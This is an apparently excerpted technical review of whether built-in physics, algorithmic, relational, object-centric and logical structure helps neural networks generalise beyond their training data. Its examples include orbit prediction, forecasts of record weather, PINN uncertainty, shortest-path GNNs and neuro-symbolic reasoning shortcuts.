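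In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large network could discover physical laws that were not built into it. They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$ for two masses at distance $r$. Trained on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and analyzed its predictions with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's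 law. In three of the formulas, the force depended on only one of the masses and not on the distance. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's law every time, so the search method did not cause the earlier failures.

The Transformer didn't need forces to predict orbits, because a planet's earlier positions are enough to trace its ellipse and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The experiment therefore shows that near-perfect predictions don't imply that a network has learned the law of gravity, and that this network can't transfer what it has learned to a closely related task. It doesn't measure accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of orbit. Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity from orbits.

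Much weaker assumptions may be enough. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the Transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and the best linear readout of a coordinate from the network's representation of the bins had an R² of 0.86, too imprecise for a law that depends on distance. In a simpler task with sine waves, Liu and colleagues' fitted formula implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality.

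The researchers replaced the bins with plain coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up over a long prediction. The network fitted ellipses when it could see a long history of positions, but it developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces when it could see only the most recent ones. Two successive positions are enough to apply Newton's equation over a short time step, so the short history is close to the second-order structure that helped the pendulum models. A designer can restrict the history in this way without knowing the law of gravity. However, an internal representation of forces is not yet evidence of better predictions on unfamiliar orbits.

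### Forecasting weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting is the largest test of built-in physics. Conventional forecasts come from simulators that start from current conditions and solve the equations of air motion. In the last few years, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have matched or beaten these simulators on average, and most of these networks have no physical law built in. Physics should help most with record-breaking weather, because the equations still hold on a day of record heat, while a network's training data may include no such day.

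*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several learned models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution simulation run by the European weather centre ECMWF. For each map cell and calendar month, a record was any value outside the range from 1979 to 2017 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

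Most of the learned models were more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made). The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

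Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, and Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dispute that conclusion. A model trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees and the old record is 41. Even a perfect model of this kind predicts 40, so it never forecasts a new record and is 2 degrees too low whenever one occurs. If the possibilities are 36 and 44, it is 4 degrees too low when the record is broken. The underestimate therefore grows with the size of the record even if the model extrapolates correctly.

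HRES is a single run of a simulator, so it can predict the 42 degrees. This explains why it predicts roughly the right number of records. Wessel and colleagues think it also explains why HRES has smaller errors on record days, but this is less convincing, because a run that matched one of the two outcomes at random would still average 40 degrees on the days that reached 42. Yet on records, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's own ensemble more than 80% of the time. Either HRES has extra information, perhaps because of its finer resolution, or the ensemble is too cool.

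### Comparing probabilities instead of single forecasts

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also tested the IFS ensemble after EMOS, a post-hoc correction that replaces its members with a bell curve fitted to earlier forecasts and outcomes. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. These are the results for heat records, with the first and last rows for forecasts three days ahead:

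| | IFS | IFS with EMOS | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over IFS | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each one forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |

In this test, built-in physics did not provide honest uncertainty about unprecedented heat. The physics-based ensemble was overconfident, and more than a third of the heat records fell outside its entire forecast range. After correction, the ensemble did as well as the learned models on this measure, but it forecast too many records, while the learned models forecast close to the right number.

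The learned models' margin over IFS depends on the dataset used to check the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's analysis of each day's weather, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their advantage, and IFS had the better Brier scores for records at midnight GMT. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models again did better, by 7 to 19%, although about half of the station records still exceeded every member of the learned ensembles.

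Van Velthoven and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid. On ERA5's heat and cold records, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against ECMWF's analysis. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records against both datasets, so Zhang and colleagues' wind result is more robust.

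They also tested four learned ensembles at increasing distances beyond the old records, using forecasts for 2022. On a score that covers both the probability and the size of a record, the learned models beat IFS on heat two days ahead by 18 to 34% at the old record and by 55 to 62% at two local standard deviations beyond it. IFS forecast such extreme heat about eight times too often, so much of the advantage came from avoiding false alarms. Only 28 cases actually went that far, and in those, WeatherNext 2's full forecasts were 18% worse than those of IFS. In the 203 cases of extreme cold, all four learned models did better than IFS. The results for wind were mixed, and the smallest model, GenCast-mini, was worse than IFS throughout.

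### What the forecasts reveal about built-in physics

These results contradict the broad claim that learned models can't forecast beyond the local record, but they don't measure the value of built-in physics, because the learned and physics-based systems also differ in resolution, starting conditions and how they form ensembles. The learned models also receive physics indirectly through ERA5, which combines observations with a physics-based simulator. And a local record may be familiar to a network trained on global data. London exceeded its July record on 19 July 2022, but such a network's training data included many hotter days elsewhere.

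To isolate the effect of the built-in physics, researchers would have to add or remove it in otherwise identical systems. Wessel and colleagues mention another useful experiment, deleting extreme events from the training data and retraining the model.

Hybrid models combine the two approaches. NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale air motion and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation. Wessel and colleagues compared it with IFS on temperatures about 1.5 kilometres up, for the year 2020. NeuralGCM did better at most heat thresholds, but the difference was not statistically significant for records. Its ensemble was also too narrow in the first days of a forecast. A press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists hybrid models among the possible remedies for poor forecasts of records, but this comparison gives that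 idea only modest support.

A much warmer climate is a harder test than a single hot day, because many inputs shift together and stay shifted. When Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues introduced NeuralGCM in 2024, they reported that it did not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. This would be expected from its design, because although the equations of motion still hold in warmer air, the neural network receives combinations of temperature and humidity that were absent from its training data, and the network's errors carry over into every later step of the simulation.

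### Error bars when the equation is wrong

A PINN usually takes a time or place as its input and outputs the solution of an equation there. For the mass on the spring, the equation is $u'' + u = 0$, where $u(t)$ is the position at time $t$ and $u''$ the acceleration. Given measured positions $y_i$ at times $t_i$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(u(t_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(u''(s_j) + u(s_j)\bigr)^2.$$

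The second part penalizes the residual, the amount by which the network violates the equation, at times $s_j$ that the designer chooses. These times need no measurements, so a network with data from the first swing can also learn to satisfy the equation during the tenth. Unlike Hamiltonian structure, this penalty is a soft bias, so the network satisfies the equation only approximately.

An ordinary PINN gives no error bars. A Bayesian PINN adds a prior over the weights and averages over all the weight settings that remain plausible. *A Statistician's Overview of Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2025) explains how to treat the equation as extra data. Each residual counts as a measurement of exactly zero, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma_r$. A small $\sigma_r$ expresses a firm belief in the equation. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty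 in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in the standard version, the user picks this value and keeps it fixed.

These artificial measurements can make the model confident in a false equation. Suppose a steady breeze pushes the mass with a force of 0.05, which the equation leaves out. The true residual is then 0.05 everywhere. With $\sigma_r = 0.1$, a single artificial measurement of zero is only half a standard deviation from that value. But 100 of them, treated as independent, put the average residual at zero with a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$, so the true value is five standard errors away. With 400 measurements, it is ten standard errors away. The designer can add as many as the computer can handle, so the error bars shrink without any new data about the spring. According to the *Statistician's Overview*, $\sigma_r$ can absorb minor discrepancies, but the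 usual Bayesian PINN has no explicit term for an error in the equation.

*Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs* (2026) tests LVM-GP, a related method that produces error bars without the computationally intensive sampling of a Bayesian PINN, with both correct and incorrect equations. With the correct equation and a few noisy measurements, the prediction errors stayed within the estimated uncertainty. When the equation's reaction term was wrong, the predictions got worse and the error bars became unreliable. Adding a second network to learn the difference between the assumed term and the true one brought the errors back within the estimated range. The uncertainty about the reaction was then larger than with the correct equation, as it should be. A Bayesian PINN with the same kind of correction performed about as well.

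Other refinements address different errors. Graf and Protopapas (2022), in *Error-Aware B-PINNs*, widen the error bars to include the gap between the network's solution and the exact solution of the equation. This helps when training has not gone well, but it doesn't account for errors in the equation itself. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes learning the noise level from the data instead of fixing it. This makes the error bars more flexible, but a model with a wrong equation might then treat the misfit as noise, much as networks with a wrong symmetry do.

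The correction network directly addresses the error in the equation, but it needs measurements that reveal the missing term. If the reaction changes at temperatures nobody has measured, the network has to extrapolate its correction there, as an ordinary neural network would.

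## Architectures shaped like algorithms, relations and objects

Many problems that no known equation describes can be solved by a known procedure. For example, one can find the shortest route between two towns by adding up road lengths and keeping the smallest total, whether the map has ten towns or ten thousand. Designers can build part of such a procedure into a network and leave the rest to training, hoping that the network will cope with inputs that are larger than its training examples, contain new items or combine familiar parts in new ways.

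### Leaving only an easy step to learn

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, call a good match between a network and a procedure algorithmic alignment. Suppose a network has $n$ trainable modules, and it would compute the right answer if they were replaced by the functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$. Let $C(f_i)$ be the number of examples a module needs to learn $f_i$ to a chosen accuracy. The alignment is good if

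$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i)$$

is small, so that every step left to the modules is easy to learn.

Their main example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths. It works on a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, where each edge has a length $w$. Every node $v$ stores the shortest distance from the source found so far and updates it by

$$d_v^{(k)} = \min_{u \in N(v)} \bigl(d_u^{(k-1)} + w_{uv}\bigr),$$

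where $N(v)$ contains the neighbours of $v$ and $v$ itself, at distance zero. Take three towns, with 2 km from A to B, 3 km from B to C and 7 km from A to C. The source is A, so it starts at 0, while B and C start at 100, a stand-in for "no route yet". After one update, B has 2 and C has 7. In the next update, C can keep its 7, go directly from A or go through B:

$$\min(7 + 0,\; 0 + 7,\; 2 + 3) = 5.$$

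A graph neural network works in much the same way, since each node repeatedly combines messages from its neighbours. If the designer builds in the minimum, the network only has to learn to add $d_u$ and $w_{uv}$. A general-purpose network that receives the whole graph at once could in principle represent the entire loop, but it has to learn all of it, which takes more examples. For the simple task of summing the squared differences between all pairs of $\ell$ objects, the paper's bound on the number of examples is of order $\ell^2$ times larger for the general-purpose network.

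That bound covers only test inputs from the training distribution, and it assumes that each module trains separately with the right answer for its own step. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu and colleagues propose a stricter condition for unfamiliar inputs, that the modules should only have to learn linear steps. ReLU networks extend in straight lines beyond their training data, so they can extrapolate $d_u + w_{uv}$. Most graph networks add up their messages instead of taking the minimum, so their modules have to approximate the minimum with a fitted curve, which fails outside the training range.

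The experiments supported this. On graphs with unfamiliar sizes, shapes and edge lengths, networks with a built-in minimum found shortest paths well, while networks that summed their messages did not. The choice between them mattered much less on familiar graphs. Errors also rose when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

A designer can also put the nonlinear step into the input. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network the quantity $m_v(x_v - x_u)/\lVert x_v - x_u\rVert^3$ for each pair of bodies, computed from the masses $m$ and positions $x$ it already had. Although this added no information, the network then extrapolated better to unseen masses and distances. But the new input is Newton's law of gravity apart from a constant, so the designer had already solved the hardest part of the problem.

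### An error bound for graphs of any size

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, turned this explanation into a guarantee. Their network has a built-in minimum operation and learns to perform $K$ updates of Bellman-Ford. Its loss is the average absolute error plus a penalty $\eta$ for each nonzero weight. The training set must include certain very simple graphs, mostly short chains.

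Nerem and colleagues prove that no network can fit these graphs with fewer nonzero weights than the algorithm requires. A network close to the minimum loss therefore has no extra nonzero weights, and the training graphs determine the values of those it has. If the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum and the training graphs contain $M$ nodes that the source can reach, then on any graph, every distance the network computes is within a factor of $1 \pm M\varepsilon$ of the correct one.

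The guarantee applies when

$$\varepsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2M(mL + mK + K)},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers in the network and $m$ the number in each module. If $L$, $m$ and $K$ are all 2, the bracket equals 10, so $M\varepsilon$ is below 1/20 and the error is below 5%. The minimum loss is also known, namely $\eta(mL + mK + K)$, so an engineer can check how close a trained network has come. This is honest uncertainty of an unusually strong kind, because the engineer has a limit on the error before the network receives a single unfamiliar graph.

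In practice, the researchers replaced the count of nonzero weights with the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to minimize. These are the average relative errors of a network trained on two updates. For six updates, the researchers ran it three times in a row:

| Nodes in test graph | Two updates, no penalty | Two updates, with penalty | Six updates, no penalty | Six updates, with penalty |
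|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| 500 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.088 | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.004 |

Both networks have the built-in minimum, but only one has the penalty that favours few weights. Over two updates, neither gets worse as the graphs grow, but repeating the network multiplies the errors of the version without the penalty by three to five. On a more varied set of test graphs, that version's error was 0.288, compared with 0.006 for the version with the penalty. So the hard constraint was not enough by itself, and adding the soft bias made a large difference.

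The tests cover only two or six updates, and a complete search of a large graph may need more. A designer who knows to build in the minimum could also simply run Bellman-Ford instead of training a network. Nerem and colleagues reply that the trained network could become part of a larger system that has to find short paths as an intermediate step. That is a reasonable use, but their experiments don't include such a system.

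### Why longer inputs may need a different memory

In sequence tasks, a longer input can also require more memory. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 such tasks, using sequences of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. They graded the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them.

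A machine can decide whether a sequence contains an even number of ones by remembering only "even" or "odd", but to reverse a sequence it has to remember every symbol. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can't reverse sequences of every length, because the number of sequences it has to tell apart grows with length. There are $2^{500}$ sequences of 500 letters *a* and *b*. Adding a stack solves the problem. A stack is a pile of symbols on which the machine can reach only the top one, so if it puts down *a*, *b*, *b*, it gets back *b*, *b*, *a*. Because a stack returns symbols in reverse, it is the wrong memory for writing a sequence out twice in its original order. That takes a tape, on which the machine can move back to the start and read again.

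The simplest model in the study was a recurrent network (RNN), which reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state of fixed size. Two others added a stack or a tape that the network learns to operate. An LSTM is a recurrent network that can also learn to count, and a Transformer looks at all the symbols at once. These are the percentages of correct symbols on the longer sequences, for the best of ten training runs:

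| Task | Memory needed | RNN | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd number of ones | Fixed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a sequence | Stack | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Write a sequence twice | Tape | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Add binary numbers | Tape | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| Multiply binary numbers | Tape | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |
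| Sort symbols | Tape, or counters | 27.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 99.3 | 91.9 |

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, or 20% for sorting. For most tasks, the theory predicts well which recurrent networks generalise. Delétang and colleagues found that the stack network had learned the expected procedure for the reversal task, putting symbols on the stack and then taking them off. Multiplication is an exception to the theory's predictions. It requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, but these networks take only a fixed number of steps per symbol, so an architecture has to allow enough steps as well as provide enough memory.

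The table reports the best of ten runs, so it shows what an architecture can learn but not how reliably it learns it. Some successful networks did slightly worse on longer sequences, because small numerical errors in the state or memory can build up from step to step.

### Transformers and longer sequences

The Transformer fails even on the even-or-odd task, which needs the least memory. A Transformer does not register the order of symbols by itself, so designers add a position signal to each one. Delétang and colleagues tested four kinds of signal, as well as no signal. Two of the four had allowed Transformers to handle longer texts in earlier work, but none fixed the failures here. The researchers suggest that positions beyond 40 produce values that the later layers have never received. In the reversal task, the first layer's activations were similar for sequences of 40 and 50 symbols but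 completely different for 150.

More data and training did not help, and Delétang and colleagues speculated that this might be a hard limit on what scale can achieve. However, their main tests required each model to answer without reading its own output. Language models today often write out intermediate results, which can serve as a tape. To work out whether 1011 has an odd or even number of 1s, a model could write "odd, odd, even, odd". Each answer depends only on the previous one and the next digit, and a longer input gets more steps. The model still has to find the next digit, so unfamiliar positions can remain a problem.

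A looped Transformer instead gets extra steps by applying the same layers repeatedly. Nerem and colleagues cite several studies in which Transformers generalise to longer sequences by learning a repeatable step. Repetition carries a risk, though, because errors in their own graph network stayed small over six updates only when the repeated step was nearly exact.

### Rules that do not depend on the items

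Someone who sees the sequence "cat, dog, cat" can continue the pattern with "key, moon, …" without ever having seen keys and moons in a sequence before. The rule concerns only which items are the same. Kerg and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, built a network called CoRelNet that has to work this way. An encoder turns each item $i$ into a list of numbers $z_i$, and the network computes how similar each pair of items is:

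$$R_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(z_i \cdot z_j).$$

Only the table $R$ reaches the part that gives the answer. Suppose the encoder represents a cat as (1, 0) and a dog as (0, 1). Before the softmax, the similarities for "cat, dog, cat" are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If a key is (0.6, 0.8) and a moon is (−0.8, 0.6), then "key, moon, key" gives the same table, so the network must give the same answer. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews a family of such models and proposes them as an explanation of how people learn abstract concepts from little experience.

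Kerg and colleagues trained CoRelNet and a Transformer on one set of shapes and tested them on another, with the same rules. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Question | Guessing | CoRelNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 50 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| Do two rows follow the same pattern? | 50 | 97.7 | 50.3 |
| Do colour and shape each match? | 25 | 47.2 | 89.1 |

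On the row task, which resembles "cat, dog, cat", the Transformer does no better than guessing. The last task shows the drawback of the bottleneck. CoRelNet does poorly on it, probably because it has only one similarity score for each pair, so two objects of the same colour may get the same score as two objects of the same shape.

CoRelNet also compares only two items at a time. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) introduces a network that combines these pairwise comparisons into relations among larger groups. On a task based on the card game Set, in which a player looks for three cards that fit together, this network was the only model tested that generalised to any real extent. So a relational architecture helps with new items if it can express the relation the task requires, but may do worse than an ordinary Transformer if it can't.

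### Scenes made of objects

The kitchen robot, which had handled only red cups and blue plates, needs another kind of separation to handle a blue cup. Object-centric networks divide a picture among a few "slots", each a list of numbers meant to describe one object. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether this helps with new combinations of shape, size and material. They set aside 20% of the possible objects and generated training pictures from the rest. The easy version used all of the rest, and each harder version used roughly half as many objects as the one before.

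The researchers compared DINOv2, a general vision model that describes a picture by 256 small patches, with a version that compresses the patches into seven slots. A second network then had to answer questions about the picture. These are the percentages of right answers for the unseen objects in CLEVRTex, one of three artificial worlds:

| Picture described by | Answering network | Easy | Medium | Hard |
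|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 2 layers | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Slots | 2 layers | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Patches | 5 layers | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Slots | 5 layers | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

Slots help most when the answering network is small. Grouping the patches into seven clusters made accuracy much worse, so compression alone doesn't explain this benefit. Kapl and colleagues conclude that object-centric models generalise better whenever data, variety or computing power is limited. But in the other two worlds, the effect of slots ranged from a loss of 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 1.6, so the advantage depends a lot on the pictures.

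They also gave the answering network a perfect list of every object's properties. After training on the easy version of CLEVRTex, it answered nearly all questions about unseen objects correctly, but its accuracy dropped notably when it trained on fewer combinations. Even a perfect division into objects doesn't ensure that the rest of the system will combine their properties correctly. Less varied training also raised accuracy on familiar objects, so an engineer who tested only on those would have chosen the training data that generalised worst.

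*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model can recover the true objects without labels under certain assumptions about how the scene produces the picture. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) extends this to new combinations of objects by adding conditions on both halves of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network whose encoder turns a picture into slots and whose decoder redraws the picture from them.

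The decoder must have a suitable structure, for example one that draws each slot separately and adds up the results. If it can draw a cup and a plate in separate scenes, it can then draw them together. The encoder has no such structure and could still misread the new scene, so the proof also requires consistency, which means the encoder must recover the slots from any picture the decoder draws. Training can enforce this by shuffling slots from different scenes, which gives the encoder new combinations without requiring new photographs.

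The blue cup is a different problem because it combines properties in a new way within a single object. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) found in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* that object-centric models can handle this case too, though with an important limitation. Wiedemer and colleagues and Brady and colleagues tested their theories on artificial data, which satisfies the assumptions much more easily than ordinary photographs do.

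### Varied data can produce the same behaviour

Networks may also learn rules of this kind without any special architecture. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small Transformers on sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB. A network was given one complete example, such as "cat dog dog", followed by "key moon", and had to supply the last word.

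To find out whether a network represented the rule separately from the words, the researchers replaced its average internal activity for one rule with that for the other. They then counted how often the answer switched to the one the other rule would give. This flip rate rose sharply with the variety of the training data:

| What varied in training | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
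|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples: 200 or 100,000 | near 0% | 100% |
| Words in the vocabulary: 50 or 500 | 0% | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words: 2 or 10 | 5% | 95% |
| Words restricted to one role, A or B: all or none | near 0% | 98% |

A more varied vocabulary also improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data. In one test, words that had appeared only as A in training appeared only as B, and vice versa. Networks trained entirely on such restricted words failed when the vocabulary had 100 words, but with a large vocabulary, networks succeeded regardless of how many words had been restricted.

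Li and Webb then removed parts of the Transformer that might favour abstract rules, and finally replaced it with a plain network without attention. The plain network also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps to reach full accuracy. They conclude that varied data, not architecture, is the main cause.

The evidence is convincing for this task, but the task leaves out the situations in which built-in structure did best. All the test words had appeared in training, even if only in the other role, whereas CoRelNet handled shapes that were absent from its training. The sequences also had a fixed length, and the plain network has separate weights for each position, so it has no rule for positions beyond that length. The experiments used small networks, which reproduced only part of the mechanism that earlier researchers had found in large language models.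 Together with the results on slots, these experiments suggest that varied data can replace relational structure if the data cover the items and lengths that the network will be given.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a solver can work out rules it has not seen before. Each puzzle in the original version, ARC-AGI-1, contains a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid of each pair becomes the second. In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and improves its answer by applying the same network repeatedly. She reported that it solved 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, more than many far larger language models of the time.

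General models have since scored far above 45% on ARC-AGI-1, which suggests that such puzzles don't require a purpose-built network. Comparing the scores doesn't isolate the effect of recursion, because the systems also differ enormously in size and training data.

According to Rocha and colleagues, systems that write a program do better on ARC-AGI puzzles that require precise combinations of steps, while networks that produce the answer directly do better at visual matching.

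### Whether these networks signal their failures

The tests of memory, relations and slots score answers only as right or wrong, so they don't measure whether a network that fails expressed doubt. If new items give CoRelNet the same similarity table as familiar ones, it reports the same confidence, so its calibration carries over. But the bottleneck also discards details that could reveal that an item is unfamiliar. If the encoder mistakes two new shapes for the same one, the rest of the network receives an ordinary table, with nothing in it that would lower the network's confidence.

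A system that considers explicit rules can identify some questions it can't answer. Suppose the only example is "cat cat cat", and the possible rules are ABA and ABB, where A and B can be the same word. Both rules fit the example, but ABA continues "key moon" with "key" and ABB continues it with "moon", so the system can report that the example doesn't determine the answer. If both rules gave the same word, it could answer with confidence, even if the words were unfamiliar.

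Rocha and colleagues tried this on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that searched among exact rules identified the 56.3% of distant questions that could be answered from the training data. Deep ensembles were confidently wrong on those questions, and scores based on distance from the training data rated them the most uncertain. The result comes from one constructed example and depends on the true rule being among those searched. If it isn't, those rules can all give the same wrong answer, as the members of an ensemble can.

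## Logical rules as prior knowledge

Sometimes the designer already knows the rule, so the system doesn't have to search for it. For example, a self-driving car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian ahead. But the camera supplies only pixels, so the system must recognize lights and pedestrians before it can apply the rule. Neuro-symbolic methods use a neural network to identify such concepts in the pixels and logic to derive the answer from them.

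### How a rule joins a network

The network, called the concept extractor, takes a picture $x$ and outputs probabilities for combinations of concepts $c$, such as "red light, no pedestrian". A logic layer then computes the probability of each answer $y$ by adding up the combinations that lead to it under the rule $K$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}[(c, y) \text{ satisfies } K]\; p(c \mid x).$$

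This version assumes that every combination leads to exactly one answer. Suppose the extractor independently gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. The car may go only if neither is present, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92.

DeepProbLog, introduced in 2018, is probably the best-known system of this type. Training adjusts only the extractor, not the logic layer, until the system's answers match the labels. The training data usually contain no labels for the concepts, because marking every light and pedestrian in every picture is expensive. The extractor therefore has to learn what a pedestrian looks like from the labels "stop" and "go" alone.

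The sum can also become very long. BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes, has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which give about 2.1 million combinations. DeepProbLog rewrites the sum in a form that is often much more compact, though the worst cases are still infeasible to compute.

### Rules at prediction time and rules used only in training

DeepProbLog keeps its logic layer when it makes predictions, so no combination of concepts can contribute to an answer that contradicts the rule. The semantic loss, another common method, uses the rule only as a training penalty. The network predicts the concepts and the answer separately, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the sum above for the correct answer. With the probabilities from the driving example, the penalty is 0.08 if the correct answer is "stop" and 2.5 if it is "go".

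After training, the designer can discard the rule, which saves memory and computation. But then nothing prevents the network from detecting a pedestrian and answering "go". In their review *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) note that such a network is guaranteed to obey the rule only if its penalty is exactly zero, and that even this guarantee may not hold for OOD inputs. A third method, Logic Tensor Networks, replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. It uses the rule at prediction time but can still give answers that break it, and it fails Rocha and colleagues' exactness criterion.

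Even a strictly enforced rule guarantees only that the answer follows from the extracted concepts. If the extractor misses a pedestrian in fog, the logic layer will derive "go" without breaking the rule.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

The extractor can also be wrong on clear pictures without causing any training errors. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut. The system fits the training answers as well as possible and obeys the rule, but its concepts don't have their intended meanings.

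Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, use an example with handwritten digits from 0 to 4. The system sees two digits and has to give their sum. The rule of addition is built in, but the training data contain only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two determine how to read 0 and 1. For the other digits, three readings fit:

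| Written digits | Correct reading (2, 3, 4) | Shortcut A (2, 3, 4 read as 3, 2, 3) | Shortcut B (2, 3, 4 read as 4, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 (training) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 + 4 (training) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 + 4 (new) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 + 2 (new) | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 + 3 (new) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The new pairs combine familiar digits in new ways, which is where built-in arithmetic should help most. The system always adds correctly, but it misidentifies the digits it is adding. In the experiments, DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks all got at least 90% of the familiar sums right, although they identified only about 43% of the digits. They got almost every sum wrong on new pairs.

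Changing the rule can also expose a shortcut. A car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops for both. If engineers reuse its concept extractor in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

### Whether a correct rule is enough

Marconato and colleagues (2023) argue, in effect, that a rule constrains a system's outputs but not the meanings of its concepts. According to them, the general consensus had been that prior knowledge makes the learned concepts behave as intended.

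The reply is right about the digits but slightly overstates the general case. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to assign the values 0 to 4 to five written digits, and the rule and four sums eliminate all but three. Any of those three gives the right answers to someone who needs only the four sums. The review concludes that shortcuts don't matter if users care only about accurate answers that obey the rule, on familiar tasks. They do matter when the concepts have to be combined in new ways, applied under a new rule or used to explain the answer.

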